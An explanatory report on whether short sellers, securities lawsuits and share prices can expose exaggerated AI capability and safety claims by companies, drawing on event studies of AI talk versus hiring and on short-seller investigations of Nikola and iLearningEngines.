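# Can financial markets discipline exaggerated AI capability and safety claims?

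## What would it take for a market to discipline an AI company's claims?

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) win money, customers and influence by what they say about it. When a developer announces that its new model writes software better than any rival's, or is safe enough for anyone to use, customers rely on the claim to sign contracts, investors to buy shares, and officials to decide how closely to scrutinize the company. Few of them can check the claim themselves. Market discipline is the pressure that the owners and traders of a company's shares and bonds put on its conduct. When they learn something bad, they sell, the price falls, and managers who want the price to recover have a reason to behave differently. In the United States, that pressure reaches company statements mainly through short sellers (traders who bet that a share price will fall), lawsuits by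 investors who paid too much, and share price movements as news spreads.

AI washing means exaggerating or inventing a company's AI abilities, or its use of AI, to impress investors or customers. The term comes from "greenwashing", which means doing the same with environmental claims. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) sorts the practice into types. Some firms relabel an ordinary rules-based program as AI, or advertise a service as fully autonomous when people do part of the work. Others keep quiet about known failures, or publish an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audit behind it.

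### Capability claims and safety claims

Elsayed's types cover claims about what AI does and claims about how responsibly a company handles it, and the two hold up differently under scrutiny. A capability claim is about what an AI system can do, how much a company uses AI, or what business AI brings in. A safety claim is about how dangerous a system is, how the developer tested it, or what safeguards and commitments apply.

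A single announcement often contains both capability and safety claims. In November 2026, the developer Anthropic released two versions of a single model. It made a capability claim in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), writing that the models had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means rewriting it in a language that a computer can check line by line. Anthropic also made a safety claim, that the Fable version has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which allow the company to offer it to all users.

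Both claims may be accurate, but checking them takes very different work. Anyone with the finished proof file can run the checking program on it and learn whether the proof holds, though only the company's own logs could confirm the 30 hours. With a safeguard, an outsider can try to trick the model into helping with an attack. One success would reveal a gap, but even a hundred failures would not rule one out. Some safety claims also rest on figures that only the company holds. At an earlier launch, Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and nobody without the session records can reproduce that number.

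Customers do some checking themselves. Simonian (2025), in *AI Washing*, a report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, focused mainly on fund managers who call their methods "AI-driven" and then cite trade secrecy when a client asks how. Simonian argued that technology firms can't do this as easily, because they sell the technology itself and customers eventually find a better product. This argument suits capability claims better than safety claims, because a business that buys a coding assistant finds out fairly soon whether it works, but the victim of a weak biology safeguard would probably not be a customer.

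### From a claim to a more careful claim

For a market to discipline a capability or safety claim, several things must happen in sequence. Someone must have both a reason to check the claim and the ability to do so. The finding must reach investors, and they must sell, causing the price to fall. The company or its managers must then face consequences they care about and make more careful claims afterward.

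The case of Nikola, a truck maker, shows most of the steps a market would need to discipline an AI company's claims. *Taming Unicorns* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), by the law professor Matthew Wansley, describes how Nikola published a video of its prototype electric truck travelling at speed. After the company's shares began trading publicly in 2020, the short seller Nathan Anderson investigated and reported that Nikola's staff had hauled the truck up a slope and filmed it rolling down out of gear. The shares lost more than half their value, and federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, opened investigations. Wansley thinks Nikola might never have been exposed if it had stayed private.

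Every link has to hold for the market to discipline a false claim. Suppose each of the six remaining links holds four times in five once the claim is out. If the links were independent, the whole chain would hold only about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Real links are not independent, since a dramatic finding spreads faster and costs the company more. The true odds are therefore better than that for a flagrant fraud and may be worse for a modest exaggeration.

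Exposing a claim is also different from changing a company's behaviour, a distinction long made in research on banks. Bliss and Flannery (2001), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, split market discipline into "monitoring", investors' ability to judge a firm's condition accurately, and "influence", their ability to make managers act on that judgement. They saw substantial evidence for monitoring. They found little evidence of influence in earlier work, and their own study of the parent companies of US banks found no strong sign that investors regularly swayed managers. However, Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues (2014), in *Do stock markets discipline US bank holding companies*, found that bank managers did adjust key strategic variables after a warning from the stock market, such as a share price much more volatile than those of the best-performing similar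 banks.

So market influence is possible, at least in banking. But banks file detailed accounts on standard forms, so investors can compare them on the same measures, while AI developers largely choose which test results to publish. A company penalized for a false statement may also become vaguer rather than more accurate, and courts tend to forgive vague praise. The people who made the claim may not bear the loss, because a falling share price hurts every shareholder but affects managers only as far as their own shares, pay and jobs depend on it.

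### How a short seller makes money

Somebody has to gain by checking an AI company's claims, and short selling is the most direct way to profit from finding that a company is worth less than people think. A short seller borrows shares, usually through a broker, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender, keeping the difference if the price has fallen.

Take a trader who borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at $50, receiving $50,000. The lender charges a fee of 10% a year. Six months later the price is $30, and the trader buys 1,000 shares for $30,000 and returns them. The gap between the sale and the repurchase is $20,000. Half a year's fee on $50,000 is $2,500, which leaves a profit of $17,500 before commissions. (In practice the fee usually follows the current value of the shares, so it would shrink somewhat as the price fell.)

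In the same example, the trader could be right and still make no money. At $5,000 a year, the fee would cancel the entire $20,000 gain if the price took four years to reach $30. If the price had instead risen to $80 after six months, the trader would have paid $80,000 to buy back the shares and lost $32,500, including the fee. An ordinary shareholder can lose only the money invested, but the SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales* warns that a short seller's possible loss has no limit, because a share price can in theory keep rising. The short seller also owes the lender any dividend the company pays while the shares are on loan.

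### Activist short sellers

Most short sellers keep their views to themselves and wait for something to push the price down, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (2024) notes. An activist short seller bets on a fall and then publishes the research behind the bet in a short report, hoping to persuade other investors to sell. Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, collected 351 such reports from 1996 to 2018 and found that the pace had risen from 2.5 a year before 2010 to 35 a year afterwards. Activists who profit from a fall have a motive to lie, but they also have reasons to be accurate. Investors sell more readily when an author's last report was right, and a false report can lead to a fraud case or a defamation suit. Even so, the theory that Brendel and Ryans relied on predicts that an author with a good reputation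 can do best by occasionally publishing a distorted report, even though this slightly damages that reputation.

### Securities class actions

Berger Montague's *Securities Class Action FAQs*, from a law firm that brings such cases, defines a securities class action as one lawsuit on behalf of all the investors who bought a company's shares during the "class period", when false statements allegedly held the price too high. The court appoints a lead plaintiff to act for everyone else. An investor who bought 100 shares at $50 during the class period and still held them when the truth came out and the price fell to $30 has lost $2,000 and may claim for it, while one who sold at $50 before the news has lost nothing. Few investors would sue alone over $2,000, but pooling thousands of such losses makes a case worth a lawyer's time. The investors' claims about the statement itself must also pass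 legal tests, which many complaints fail.

Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) counted 121 new securities class actions in those six months. Only 15 concerned AI, but they accounted for $385 billion of the $529 billion in alleged losses. These losses are measured by the drop in the companies' market value at the end of the class period, and no court has awarded damages close to that amount.

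Lawsuits and short reports often come together. In *Active Short Selling by Hedge Funds*, Appel, Bulka and Fos studied 252 short campaigns and found that the targets' shares lost about 7% more around the announcement than the market's movement would predict. The press, other short sellers and plaintiffs' lawyers played an important part in the campaigns. A short seller's investigation can thus supply the evidence for a lawsuit, which is a second, slower penalty after the fall in share price.

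### What a share price can carry

A share price can also combine information from many investors, none of whom has all of it. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) makes the general argument about goods. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. With shares, one trader knows a supplier, another has read an engineering paper, a third notices that the first two are selling, and each trade nudges the price.

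The classic example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, followed the shares of the four main contractors that day. Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell 11.86%, while the other three fell between 2.1% and 3.3%. More than four months later, a presidential commission blamed the seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters, which lost their resilience in the cold. Maloney and Mulherin estimated that the company's greater dependence on NASA would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. They also estimated that the $200 million drop in its market value roughly matched what the disaster eventually cost it. They could not identify whose trades had brought the information to the market.

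The shuttle case is a favourable one for market discipline, because an explosion sends traders looking for a culprit within minutes, whereas an inflated capability claim prompts no such search. Prices can also reflect mistakes. On September 8, 2008, an old article about the 2002 bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online. Traders thought it was new, and the shares fell by as much as 76% in a few minutes before the exchange halted trading.

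### Listed and private companies

All of this requires shares that people can trade. A listed company's shares trade on a stock exchange such as Nasdaq, where anyone can buy them. A private company sells its shares in closed deals, mostly to wealthy individuals and financial institutions, who cannot easily resell them. Platt (2023), in *Unicorniphobia*, described two alternative sets of rules for America's largest companies. Public companies publish regular accounts and risk disclosures and face short sellers, analysts, SEC investigations and investor lawsuits, while private companies mostly do not.

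Anderson could not have bet against Nikola while it was private, because he would have had no shares to borrow and no open market to sell them in. Lawsuits are still possible. *Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2021) stresses that Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against fraud in buying and selling securities, covers private shares too, though scrutiny and enforcement there are relatively light. But a private company publishes less that a plaintiff could use as evidence, and its shares have no daily price whose fall would measure the harm.

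The price of a private company also leaves out the views of doubters. Wansley compared venture capital, the money that specialist funds put into young companies, to an auction. If nine funds think a startup is a fraud and the tenth believes in it, the tenth invests, and the company's official value is based on what the tenth paid. On a stock exchange, the other nine could sell or sell short and push the price down. In the private market, they gain nothing by speaking up, and they want to keep a reputation for being friendly to founders. Even the fund that invested has limited reason to investigate closely, since it expects most of its startups to disappoint and loses about as much in a scandal as in any other failure.

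A private company's exaggerated claims can still be exposed, as when a newspaper reporter first cast serious doubt on those of the blood-testing company Theranos. But by then Theranos had been selling tests for years, and it later voided or corrected nearly a million test results.

Whether pushing such companies to list on a stock exchange would improve their conduct is disputed. Jones, in *Untamed Unicorns*, blames the scandals at Theranos, Uber and others on the way startups raise money and on four decades of loosened securities law. Platt replies that listed companies have dangerous incentives of their own, and doubts that the proposed reforms would have prevented much of the harm at Uber or Theranos. He also argues that earlier public scrutiny might well have slowed the work that led to Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Before it listed in 2018, Moderna was secretive and overhyped, with no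 product on the market and a chief executive given to extravagant claims. Platt's objection is more about whether exposure improves companies' conduct than about whether listing exposes them, and even Wansley grants that nobody yet knows whether private startups are more prone to scandal.

Some leading AI developers are now publicly traded and others are not. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). To list its shares, the company had to publish a prospectus, which tells buyers what they are buying and what could go wrong. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus has little on the risks to everyone else. Securities law requires little more, because it protects people who buy shares and covers a statement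 about safety mainly when they would lose money if it were false.

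## Do share prices see through exaggerated AI claims?

A lower share price can discipline a company only if investors can eventually tell an empty AI claim from a real one. The broadest evidence on whether American investors can do this comes from Boyuan Li's *AI Washing* (2025), which compares what 721 listed companies told investors about AI between 2016 and mid-2024 with the AI specialists they employed. Li left out technology companies to study firms that use AI in their own business rather than sell it.

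### Talk and walk

Li calls the claims "talk" and the hiring "walk". Li measured talk from earnings calls, the quarterly calls in which managers present results to investors and analysts. Li used only the managers' prepared remarks, which carry the message the company wants to send. For each year, a language program listed the 100 terms that appeared in contexts most like those of "AI", so the list changed as the vocabulary did. ChatGPT then filtered the passages containing those terms, keeping only those about AI work that the company was doing in-house with skilled staff. The talk score is the sum of the remaining terms, weighted by how close they are in meaning to "AI", divided by the length of the remarks.

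A call can score highly with only a few of these terms. If a manager speaks for 4,000 words and uses five of them, each with a weight of 0.8, the score is 100 × (5 × 0.8) / 4,000 = 0.10. The average score is 0.009, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is 0.051. Five mentions therefore put the call nearly two standard deviations above average, because most calls contain no such talk.

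Walk is the share of a company's jobs that involve AI. Li measured it using résumé data from the firm Revelio Labs, counting positions whose descriptions contain a term from the same yearly list. On average, these made up 0.4% of positions. Li then checked the measure against patents and found that companies with more walk went on to produce more AI patents, and more valuable ones, while companies with more talk produced slightly fewer.

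Companies that talk more about AI also employ more AI specialists, but mainly because large, well-funded firms tend to do both. When Li compared each company with its own past, talk about AI over the previous eight quarters did not predict AI hiring. It had predicted hiring before 2019, which suggests that talk became a less reliable guide as AI became more fashionable.

Li's poster for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting reports 246 incidents of AI washing between 2016 and mid-2022. In each, a company talked about its AI plans on a call and then hired nobody for AI work in the next two years. This test misses companies that made exaggerated promises but hired one specialist. It also counts companies that honestly changed their minds or retrained existing staff, so the 246 incidents are better evidence of unfulfilled plans than of lies.

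### What the talk earned

To see how investors responded, Li used an event study. The researcher picks an event, such as an earnings call, and a window of days around it, then estimates what the share would have returned without the event. The difference is the abnormal return. A common version is:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. If β is 1.2, α is zero and the market rises 1%, the share should rise 1.2%. If the share instead rises 3%, its abnormal return is 1.8%. Adding up the daily abnormal returns in the window gives the cumulative abnormal return, and averaging this over many events cancels out much of the unrelated noise. Li used a simpler version that subtracts the market's return from the share's.

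According to the poster, one standard deviation more talk about AI went with a gain of about 0.2% over the three days around the call, while AI hiring had no effect in that window. Over the following year, the gain from talk turned into a loss of about 1.9%, while one standard deviation more hiring went with a gain of about 9.3%. For a company worth $5 billion, the early gain from talk would be about $10 million and the later loss about $95 million.

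The 9.3% figure is for a one-standard-deviation increase in walk, which in Li's sample is about 1.2 percentage points of the workforce, or three times the average level. Few companies increased walk that much, and those that could afford to may also have had better prospects for other reasons.

The estimates changed between versions. In the July 2025 paper, AI talk alone was still associated with gains almost a year and a half of trading days later. Talk was associated with a loss, about 1.2% per standard deviation of talk, only at companies that had no AI staff for the next four quarters. The estimated gain from hiring was about 25% over that longer window. Part of the difference may come from the definition of talk, since the paper counted statements about current AI work and the poster counted statements about future plans, which are easier to abandon. In both versions, investors bid up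 shares at once on AI talk and marked them down only months later if the talk was unsupported. Investors cannot see hiring on the day of the call, and those who suspect a claim is exaggerated face costs and risks in betting against a popular share.

Professional investors seem to have been quicker to discount empty AI talk. Li identified 98 funds whose prospectuses described a strategy of investing in companies that develop or rely heavily on AI. One standard deviation more walk went with about 0.28 more of these funds holding a company's shares, compared with an average of 0.83. The same increase in talk went with about 0.05 more, but that gain vanished if the company had no AI staff over the next four quarters. The funds held back before those quarters had passed, so they apparently had other ways of judging the claim. However, empty talk hardly reduced the number of funds holding a company's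 shares. The pattern across all funds was similar but statistically weaker.

### Who gains before the price falls back

If share prices take a year to correct for exaggerated AI claims, executives can profit in the meantime. Li compared companies whose chief executives' personal wealth moved most with the share price against those whose chief executives' wealth moved least. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more in the first group than in the second, with little or no extra hiring to match.

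Companies also talked much more about AI on calls in the week before selling new shares, without a similar rise in hiring. Share prices responded to this talk about seven times as strongly as usual, which would be about 1.4% if the usual response is 0.2%. A company that sells $500 million of new shares at a price 1.4% too high collects roughly $7 million extra from the buyers, who bear the loss when the price falls back.

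Allbirds shows how large the gain can be in an extreme case. In April 2026 the company, known for its wool trainers, made a vague announcement that it would move into AI, and its shares rose by about 600%. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot*, treated the surge as a case of AI washing. Allbirds also intended to take the name NewBird AI and to stop being a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a business to social aims as well as profit.

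By mid-June Allbirds had settled on the name Smartbird, hired a new chief executive and doubled its financing to $100 million, according to Constantin (2026, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*). It was now an AI infrastructure company, but it had no customers or data centres. A week later, Walk-Morris (2026, *Allbirds officially changes name, appoints new CEO*) reported that Nadia Carlsten was replacing Joe Vernachio as chief executive.

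It is debatable whether this was exaggeration. A plan to enter a new business is not false just because the business does not exist yet, and hiring a chief executive and raising $100 million are real steps towards it. The episode is still awkward for market discipline, because investors bought the shares even though the shoe company's lack of any record in AI was public knowledge. Perhaps they expected other people to buy too. Li's results suggest that any correction could take a year.

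### Exaggeration in Chinese shares

In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) studied about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025, excluding banks and software firms. Their measure covers pictures as well as words, to catch companies that write cautiously in formal reports and then exaggerate in slides and charts.

Their score starts with how densely AI terms appear in a company's reports and presentations. Qwen-VL, an AI model that reads images as well as text, then compares the charts and slides with the words around them and gives an exaggeration score between 0 and 1. A chart with model specifications or measured accuracy that matches the text scores near 0. A stock picture beside grand claims scores near 1. The final score is:

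risk score = term density × (1 + exaggeration)

Two companies that use AI terms equally often can therefore differ by a factor of two. The model's exaggeration scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores on 500 documents.

To measure the "walk" side, Wen and Guo combined the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and data assets, and the share of pay that went to research staff. They labelled a company as AI washing when its risk score was in the top 30% of its industry that quarter and its investment over the next four quarters was in the bottom half. About 12% of the observations met both conditions. This is a rougher measure of AI work than Li's because research pay, for instance, also covers staff who don't work on AI.

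The price pattern resembled the American one but was larger. A risk score one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain of about 1.2% in the days around an earnings announcement. Over 180 days, that gain was no longer statistically detectable for companies in general. At companies with the AI-washing label, each extra standard deviation was associated with a return about 7.4 percentage points lower than at other companies.

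That correction is hard to interpret. The label depends on investment over the following year, so nobody could have applied it on the day of the announcement, and it covers the same months as the falling price. A company whose business is going badly may cut research and lose market value whether or not it exaggerated. Wen and Guo controlled for profits, debt and growth, but such controls rarely capture everything investors can see.

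Investors with long horizons, such as social security funds and large mutual funds, reduced their holdings in the labelled companies, and reduced them more where the claims were stronger. Short-term investors bought shares in these companies. Wen and Guo's explanation is that the long-term funds visit companies and can see whether any AI work is going on. This is plausible, since a visitor can ask to meet the engineers, but it remains a hypothesis because their tables track shareholdings and contain no data on visits. They concede that the evidence is indirect and suggest that later researchers use inspection records.

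Another result suggests that exaggeration is a habit. Companies labelled as AI-washing had also talked more than their industry peers about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, and Wen and Guo found no sign that they had gone on to do real business in either. Whatever effect this had on their share prices, it did not stop them from exaggerating again with AI.

### Frontier models

Neither study covers the companies that build AI. Hiring would be a poor test of their claims anyway, because model developers employ AI specialists whether or not their models are as good as they say. Most leading developers were also private until recently, so researchers have studied how new models affect other companies' share prices.

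Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured weekly growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They ranked listed companies' exposure to AI by how closely their share prices had moved with that growth. The most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days around model releases from frontier developers (29 releases), and the response was weaker around releases from other developers (36 releases).

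So investors treated a frontier release as news and distinguished it from a lesser one. But they were revising their view of which companies stand to gain from AI, which is only indirectly related to judging a developer's benchmark scores. The exposed companies included many retailers. Much of the repricing also happened in weeks without a frontier release. The most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 0.60% a week across the whole sample, and by 0.34% a week once Borri and colleagues removed the weeks with frontier releases.

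Comparing market reactions to two Chinese AI models helps show which claims investors acted on. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by a Bank of Italy economist, compares DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Both developers let others download their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The broad market fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies bore the losses.

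| Price change | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | no data | −35.1% |

When DeepSeek released R1, it made claims about both ability and cost. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, on tests of mathematics and science, and anyone could download R1 and try it. Its price was also public, at $2.19 per million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Outsiders were least able to verify the claim about training cost. DeepSeek put the base model at about $5.6 million, while a widely cited estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4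 was $79 million.

Taboga attributes the price moves to DeepSeek's cost claim. Nvidia's shares fell because, if developers could train a leading model for a few million dollars, they would need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed. But DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and trial runs, came largely from the company itself, and was later doubted by analysts. Investors' conclusion that chip demand would be lower was even less accurate. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper models led people to use them much more, and weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from about half a trillion tokens at R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026.

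The 17% fall may still have been reasonable when it happened, because investors had to weigh a real possibility that chip demand would shrink. But the episode shows that a hard-to-check claim about cost could move a market more than a capability that anyone could test for free.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a near-frontier model at a near-frontier price and made no comparable claim about cost. The claim about ability held up when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third among all models a day after its release. Running the tester's full set of evaluations cost 29% less with K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 produced text at about half the speed.

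The falls in share prices were fairly consistent with this. Zhipu AI had sold the highest-scoring model with downloadable weights until K3 arrived, and its shares lost more than a third of their value. Alibaba and Tencent also build models but have other large businesses, and their shares barely moved. Investors seem to have correctly seen K3 as a new competitor to specialist developers. K3's lead over most American models was brief. Within days, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computers to serve everyone, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored higher.

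Investors mostly see benchmark scores, and a good score can still overstate a model's ability. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of querying its Claude models about 3.4 million times to copy their skills, a practice called distillation. Moonshot neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3. Taboga points out that copying may raise benchmark scores more than it improves work on long tasks, because the copy has not learned to recover from its own errors. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it goes wrong at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

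Share prices can react to a claim, even correctly, without penalizing the company that made it. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had listed shares when it released its model. If DeepSeek understated the cost of training R1, Nvidia's shareholders lost money because of it, while DeepSeek lost nothing on the stock exchange.

### What an event study can and cannot show

Event studies are good at showing that investors learned something they considered important, but it is harder to identify what they learned because other news arrives on the same days. Both of Taboga's windows overlapped with earnings season, and the one for Kimi K3 also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga reports price changes without adjusting for these influences, and warns that the true effect of a release could be larger or smaller than the fall in the table.

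Comparing affected companies with unaffected ones can show whether a change in trading is specific to the companies an AI announcement affects. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a study of announcements about AI agents, examined trading around one made on February 24, 2026. Volume roughly doubled for companies that sell services AI agents might replace or support, but it also roughly doubled for the comparison companies, which were supposed to have little at stake. Either something else was happening that day or the announcement affected the comparison companies more than expected.

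The 1.7% gap that Borri and colleagues found around frontier releases shrank to 0.9% when they allowed for company size, recent price trends and other traits known to affect returns, so about half of the apparent reaction to AI news may have had little to do with AI. The remaining gap was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient threshold that chance alone would meet one time in ten.

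The choice of window can change the answer. R1 came out on January 20, 2025, but prices fell mainly between January 24 and 27, after outsiders had published analyses and user numbers. A three-day window starting at the release would have missed the fall. In Li's results, the same talk is followed by a 0.2% gain over three days but a 1.9% loss over a year.

Share returns are noisier over longer windows. Suppose a share typically moves 2% a day for unrelated reasons. Over three days those movements add up to about 3.5% (2 × √3), but over 250 trading days they reach about 32% (2 × √250). A loss of 1.9% is therefore undetectable in any one company and appears only in an average over thousands of observations. Li's findings can describe listed companies in general, but an investor could not use them to show that a particular company's price had fallen because its AI claims were hollow.

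Long windows also overlap when events come close together. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025. Each window ran from 15 trading days before the release, to catch leaks, until 15 days after it. The 47 windows of 31 days total 1,457 days, but the period had only about 700 trading days, so an average day fell into about two windows. Björkegren therefore estimated all the releases together, which works if their effects are additive.

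The same study shows that results depend heavily on which releases a researcher includes. Earlier work by Andrews and Farboodi, mostly on models whose weights are secret, had found that interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell around releases. Björkegren added models with downloadable weights and found that rates rose around those releases by about as much as they fell around the others, roughly a tenth of a percentage point. When pooled, the releases had almost no effect. Attributing these movements to AI also assumes that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves interest rates.

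Even a clean event study measures only how investors' beliefs changed, so judging whether those beliefs were true takes separate evidence. Li used hiring, and Wen and Guo used patents and spending, but these are proxies for the accuracy of a claim. Regulators' findings are a more direct measure. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo (2026) compared their labels for a larger set of Chinese companies with the securities regulator's enforcement records, and reported that the labels caught 91% of the confirmed violations. But the regulator had confirmed violations in only 1,247 company-quarters, while a simple screen for loud claims and low investment flagged 21,847. The remaining cases may be innocent, or the regulator may never have investigated them.

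Researchers could use independent test scores to check whether prices moved more for frontier models that later proved as good as their developers had claimed. Björkegren ran a related check using ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The movement in interest rates did not vary meaningfully with a model's rating. This is only weak evidence that investors overlook quality, because bonds respond to expectations about the whole economy and the check covered only 47 releases. A similar check on the shares of newly listed developers would be more informative, but Anthropic's had been trading for barely two weeks by early December 2026.

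## What have short sellers found when they investigated AI companies?

Activist short sellers investigate one company at a time and publish evidence that others can check, so they can show that a particular company has invented its customers, which averages like Li's cannot. Since 2020, their reports have criticized companies over their technology, revenue, managers' conduct and legal risks.

### Nikola's staged demonstration

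The best-known case of a short seller exposing a staged demonstration involves Nikola, a truck maker. The case is relevant to AI companies because they also use demonstrations to sell products that outsiders cannot yet try. When Nathan Anderson's firm, Hindenburg Research, attacked Nikola in September 2020, the company had almost no revenue and a market value of about $20 billion. Two days earlier, Nikola had announced a deal to give General Motors an 11% stake, worth about $2 billion, mostly in return for engineering work. Many investors took the deal as proof that the technology was real.

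The most damaging claim in Hindenburg Research's *Nikola* was about a January 2018 video of a Nikola truck that was only rolling downhill. The firm could check the video without any knowledge of fuel cells. It had text messages from a former employee describing how staff had staged the video, and its investigators examined the road where it was filmed.

Other claims were just as easy to check. Trevor Milton, Nikola's founder and executive chairman, had said that the headquarters roof carried 3.5 megawatts of solar panels, but aerial photographs showed none. In July 2020 he said that five trucks were coming off an assembly line in Germany, but a spokesperson for Bosch, the partner building them, confirmed that it had not made any yet. One haulage company had placed reservations worth roughly $3.5 billion, about a third of Nikola's order book, and Hindenburg Research found that it had $1.3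 million in cash. Much of the report, though, relied on insiders and internal records. Hindenburg spoke to whistleblowers, business partners and former employees, and reviewed internal emails, text messages, recorded calls and photographs. Some of the photographs showed that at the truck's 2016 launch, a power cable ran up through the stage into the truck to make its electrical systems seem to work.

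Nikola at first called the allegations false without answering any of them, and its shares then dropped as much as 18% (Nicola and Welch, 2020, *Nikola shares slump after blanket denial of short-seller report*). Three days later, it issued a fuller denial accusing Hindenburg of distortions (Ludlow, 2020, *Nikola releases fuller denial of short seller Hindenburg's allegations*). Its defence of the video was about wording, and Futurism quoted Nikola's argument that it had never stated the truck was moving under its own power.

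That defence is relevant to AI demonstrations, because a video can mislead without containing a false sentence. A company could show its software finishing a task and leave out the failed attempts or the person who stepped in halfway. An engineer studying the footage might not notice, but someone who was there would know, as the former employee did at Nikola. Governance for Stakeholders' *Case study on Nikola SPAC* (2021) recounts that Nikola eventually admitted the truck had only been rolling downhill.

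Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, took out about $70 million around the time of the company's listing. He also negotiated a cut in the lock-up, the period after a listing when insiders may not sell, from a year to 180 days. A jury convicted him of fraud in October 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. Nikola filed for bankruptcy in February 2025, and President Trump pardoned Milton the following month. The market caught the exaggeration and shareholders lost heavily, but the pardon kept Milton, the man most responsible, out of prison.

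### iLearningEngines and its missing customers

iLearningEngines, a software firm based near Washington, described itself as an early pioneer of AI for businesses. It told investors that it had more than 1,000 corporate customers, over four million users and revenue of $420.6 million in 2023. Figures like these are capability claims too.

The company joined the Nasdaq in April 2024 by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell that sells shares to the public and then looks for a private business to buy. The shell's investors had the right to take their money back, and withdrawals had shrunk its fund from $287.5 million to $5.9 million by the time the merger closed. The company's market value still peaked at about $1.5 billion that July.

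Hindenburg Research's *iLearningEngines*, published on August 29, 2024, starts from an oddity in the company's own filings. Almost all its business went through one firm, identified only as the "Technology Partner". In 2023 this partner collected $389.4 million from customers on the company's behalf, or 92.6% of its revenue, and charged the company $388.2 million for services. The two firms offset these sums, so a year of apparently booming business left iLearningEngines with a net gain of $1.2 million, which went toward reducing a debt to the partner.

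Hindenburg explained how netting invented revenue against invented costs at a friendly firm abroad would solve three problems for a fraud. Real customers rarely agree to take part, so the fake sales need a friendly counterparty. Fake sales also bring in no cash, so unpaid bills pile up in the accounts, where an auditor may notice them. And because fake sales cost nothing to deliver, profit margins look impossibly high unless the company invents expenses too.

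The SEC had asked iLearningEngines about the partner before the listing. In November 2023 the company replied that the partner was not a related party, meaning a firm with ownership, management or family ties to the company. To test that answer, Hindenburg Research first had to identify the partner. The filings implied that the agreement with the partner began on July 1, 2019, and a bank loan document from April 2024 mentioned a "Master Agreement" of the same date between iLearningEngines and a Dubai firm, Experion Technologies.

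Public records showed links between Experion and iLearningEngines. An archived copy of Experion's website from 2020 listed Harish Chidambaran, the chief executive of iLearningEngines, as its American contact, at his home address. Indian company records named two senior iLearningEngines employees among the three directors of Experion's Indian affiliate. Records from the United Arab Emirates showed that another senior employee's brother owned 45% of an Experion company there.

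Hindenburg also investigated iLearningEngines' customers. The company claimed $138 million of revenue from India in 2022, but its only Indian subsidiary reported about $853,000 for the financial year that ended in March 2023. Sales made through the partner might never have appeared in the subsidiary's books, so the customers' own revenue and contracts are better evidence. The Indian school that the company promoted most had total revenue of about $649,000. In the United States, Hindenburg estimated that the company's figures implied about $45 a year for each user it had gained by buying an Oklahoma training firm. The public contracts Hindenburg found were for far less. A Florida school district, for example, was paying $2.75 per employee, or about $1,278 a year.

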